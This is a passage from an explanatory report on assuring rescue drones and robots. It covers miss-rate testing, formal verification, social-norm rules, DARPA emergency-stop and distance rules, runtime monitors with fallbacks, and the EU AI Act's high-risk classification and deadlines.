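The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the drone flies 30 times over ten volunteers who stay in the same places, and finds all ten each time. That makes 300 successful detections, apparently enough for the 1% claim. But if clothing and position determine whether the detector finds someone, the later flights only repeat the first. The test then contains ten independent trials and supports a miss rate below 26%. The correct limit probably lies between 1% and 26%, but nobody can narrow it down from these flights, because without any misses there is no way to tell whether misses tend to affect the same people.

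Moving the volunteers, changing their clothes and using new sites would help. Testing the difficult conditions separately would also help, because a detector can have a low average miss rate and still miss nearly everyone in one group. But five poses, four kinds of light, five degrees of visibility and four types of ground make 400 combinations, and proving the 1% claim for each would take 119,600 trials in total. A team has to choose the combinations that seem most dangerous and admit that it hasn't tested the others.

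The calculation also assumes that future scenes will resemble the randomly chosen test scenes, which is false when someone attacks the system. Suppose one in 100,000 arrangements of objects makes the detector overlook a person. A random test of 299 scenes has about a 0.3% chance of including that arrangement, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. For deliberate attacks, the safety case should include assumptions about what the attacker can do, such as leave objects at the site or jam satellite navigation. Skilled testers can then spend a fixed time trying to break the system. If three of them try for two weeks and fail, the result is useful evidence, but nobody can convert it into a miss rate.

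### What formal verification proves

Testing examines only some cases, while formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. For the survivor drone, engineers might prove that its control software always starts the flight home while enough battery remains to get there. The proof would assume that the battery gauge is accurate and that the headwind stays below some limit. In a stronger wind, the proof would still be correct, but it would not guarantee that the drone turns back in time.

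Proofs about neural networks are harder to use. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. Such a proof gives little assurance that the answer would stay the same in rain, which changes many pixels by larger amounts and in patterns.

A firefighting drone shows how far these methods have got. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 11 case studies from a research workshop. The drone looks for a fire on the wall of a building, flies close and sprays it. A depth camera and a thermal camera guide it, and a separate small computer controls the pump and nozzle.

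The firefighting drone's engineers described its software and hardware in the modelling languages RoboChart and RoboSim. They can use these models to generate simulations automatically, search for revealing tests, and compare the drone's observed behaviour with the model's predictions. A method like this could show that the pump never starts until the software reports that the nozzle is aimed at the fire. But whether a hot patch on a wall is a fire depends on perception, and Farrell and colleagues list uncertain perception, machine-learned sensing and approval for operation as open problems. They consider the drone far from ready for unrestricted use.

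Physical tests can also expose mistakes in a model. In another case study by the same researchers, on a robot that grasps debris in space, some requirements appeared to hold in simulation but conflicted with the limits of the real hardware. A fire service should therefore ask which results came from the model and which came from tests of the aircraft.

### Turning social norms into rules

Some requirements concern how a robot treats people. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules turn such requirements into conditions and actions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, but if the undressed user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

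A rule for the rescue drone could have the same form:

*When the drone finds a person, it moves closer to take a clearer picture, unless the person waves it away, in which case it retreats and alerts the team, unless the person then stops moving, in which case it returns.*

The order of the exceptions matters because, under the scheme in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the last exception that applies takes priority. The drone would therefore return to someone who had waved it away and then appeared to collapse. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that is right, since the person may only have sat down.

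Once the rules are in a logical form, standard software can reason about them, as *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) explains. This could reveal, for example, that the drone's rule conflicts with another that sends it home when its battery is low. Engineers can also check a robot's design against the rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the robot finished its current task before responding to an emergency. The checking tool found the violation and produced a sequence of events leading to it. The drone would make a similar mistake if it finished photographing a street before reporting a badly injured person.

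The check depends on the robot recognising the conditions. If the detector mistakes a wave for a call for help, the drone will follow its rule and still do the wrong thing. SLEEC rules also can't settle whether the ranking should favour urgency or the number of lives saved, because they govern responses to particular situations, not the system's overall aim.

### Stopping a robot near a casualty

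Physical safeguards can limit the harm when software fails. DARPA requires three kinds of emergency stop in its contest:

- The team has a wireless stop. Ground robots must come to rest within 30 seconds, while drones hover or return to their launch point.
- The organisers have their own wireless stop, compulsory for ground robots and optional for drones. It pauses a robot without cutting its power, so that a legged robot doesn't fall over.
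- Every machine heavier than 10 kilograms carries a red button that must bring it to rest within five seconds.

The wireless stop alone can't protect a casualty. At the contest's speed limit of 5 metres per second, a ground robot could travel 150 metres in the 30 seconds allowed for stopping. Most should stop much sooner, but they would still move briefly after the command.

DARPA also sets minimum distances from casualties. Ground robots must stay 2 metres away. The distance for drones increases with weight, from 1 metre below 175 grams to 6 metres between 300 grams and 5 kilograms, and 10 metres above that. At their speed limits, a ground robot would cover 2 metres in 0.4 seconds and a two-kilogram drone would cover 6 metres in the same time. Both therefore need to slow down near people and detect them without waiting for an operator. A larger gap is safer but makes it harder to see whether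 someone is breathing, so a light drone may be better for a close look.

A geofence is a boundary in the navigation software that the robot may not cross. In the contest, robots must also report their positions between one and four times a second. A drone flying at the limit of 15 metres per second and reporting once a second moves 15 metres between reports. A geofence around a damaged gas tank should allow for that distance plus the drone's stopping distance. It also depends on accurate position data, so false satellite signals can defeat it.

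The safe response to a lost radio link depends on where the drone is. Outdoors it can usually fly back, but inside a building it is likely to crash if it tries. DARPA tells teams to make small drones land where they are instead, and the drones may not take off again during that run. At a real disaster, a drone that does this could land on someone.

Standard tests can show whether a robot has the basic abilities these safeguards depend on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed many such tests with emergency responders, and ASTM International publishes them as standards. Each measures a single ability, such as climbing stairs, crossing uneven blocks or reading an eye chart through the robot's camera. Laboratories can build the same simple apparatus and compare results.

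Repeating a run on one course makes more sense here, because the claim concerns that course. If a robot crosses a set of blocks thirty times without failing, that supports a claim that its failure rate there is below about 10%. The runs don't show how the robot will cope with loose rubble, and no stair-climbing test can show whether its software puts casualties in the right order.

### Monitors and fallback modes

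A safety case describes a setting, so something has to notice when the drone leaves it. A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches the system in operation and triggers a safe response when an assumption fails. Bloomfield and colleagues divide this work between three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. For the survivor drone, they might work like this:

| Guard | What it checks | Fallback |
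|---|---|---|
| Environment | Light, wind and smoke | Mark the area "not effectively searched" and try another sensor |
| Health | Battery, cameras and position | Fly home, or land at a place chosen in advance |
| Behaviour | Distance from people, sudden changes in the ranking | Hover and ask the operator, or show an unranked list |

The fallback needs testing as much as the normal mode. Hovering, for example, gives a drone's operator time to think but uses up the battery. If the ranking fails, the ground team has to work from an unranked list, which it will probably do badly if it has never practised.

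An ordinary monitor can't count the survivors a drone overlooks, because nobody knows where they are. But if rescuers' radios report their positions, software can check whether the detector finds them when the drone passes over. This check would have revealed the problem in Nara, where a detector missed searchers. Rescuers in bright vests are easier to find than survivors, so missing them is a good reason to stop trusting the detector, but finding them is only weak evidence that it would find survivors.

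A monitor that raises too many false warnings can also do harm. If it checks once a second and wrongly interrupts the flight once in 10,000 checks, it will stop about 11% of twenty-minute flights, and an operator may then switch it off. The monitor should have its own sensor where possible, so that it doesn't fail together with the detector. In the nuclear inspection case that Farrell and colleagues describe, the safety system has to be physically separate from the controls. A small drone can't carry a second copy of everything, so its designers have to choose which failures justify the weight of a backup.

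The safety case needs another review after each software update. An update that improves detection at noon may worsen it at dusk, and the monitor's old limits may no longer suit the new software.

### Which rescue robots does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI. Annex III of the Act includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. It also includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The classification depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so two identical-looking robots can have different legal duties:

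- **Software that chooses which collapsed building a fire crew visits first** is high-risk, because it sets dispatch priorities.
- **A robot that assigns casualties to triage categories** is very likely high-risk, because it triages emergency patients.
- **The survivor drone** is less certain. Its ranking directs rescuers who are already at the scene, which a court might or might not regard as dispatch. The fire service would be wise to assume that it does.
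- **A snake robot that only sends back video** is not on this list, since a person makes all the decisions about priority.

The Act has an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow preparatory task. A manufacturer's argument that its detector only prepares images for a reviewer is weak if the reviewer never sees the images the detector rejects.

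The Act excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a triage robot that an army uses only for its own wounded. The Act can apply if a company sells the same robot to a civilian ambulance service, or if the army uses it to rescue flood victims. The preamble gives humanitarian use as an example of a change that ends the exclusion. Military funding for the original research does not affect whether the Act applies.

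The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on sale when the duties start may remain exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although the original Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

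Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives a European committee time to publish technical standards. A manufacturer that follows the relevant standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties, which include managing risks, keeping records, providing for human oversight, and achieving suitable accuracy and security. The Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate for a rescue drone or a required number of test volunteers.

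A fire service buying the survivor drone before December 2027 can put such requirements in the purchase contract. It could insist on seeing every test result, including failed attempts, and on repeating the hidden tests with its own volunteers after each update. It should also reserve the right to ground the drone without paying a penalty if the detector starts missing the service's own crew.
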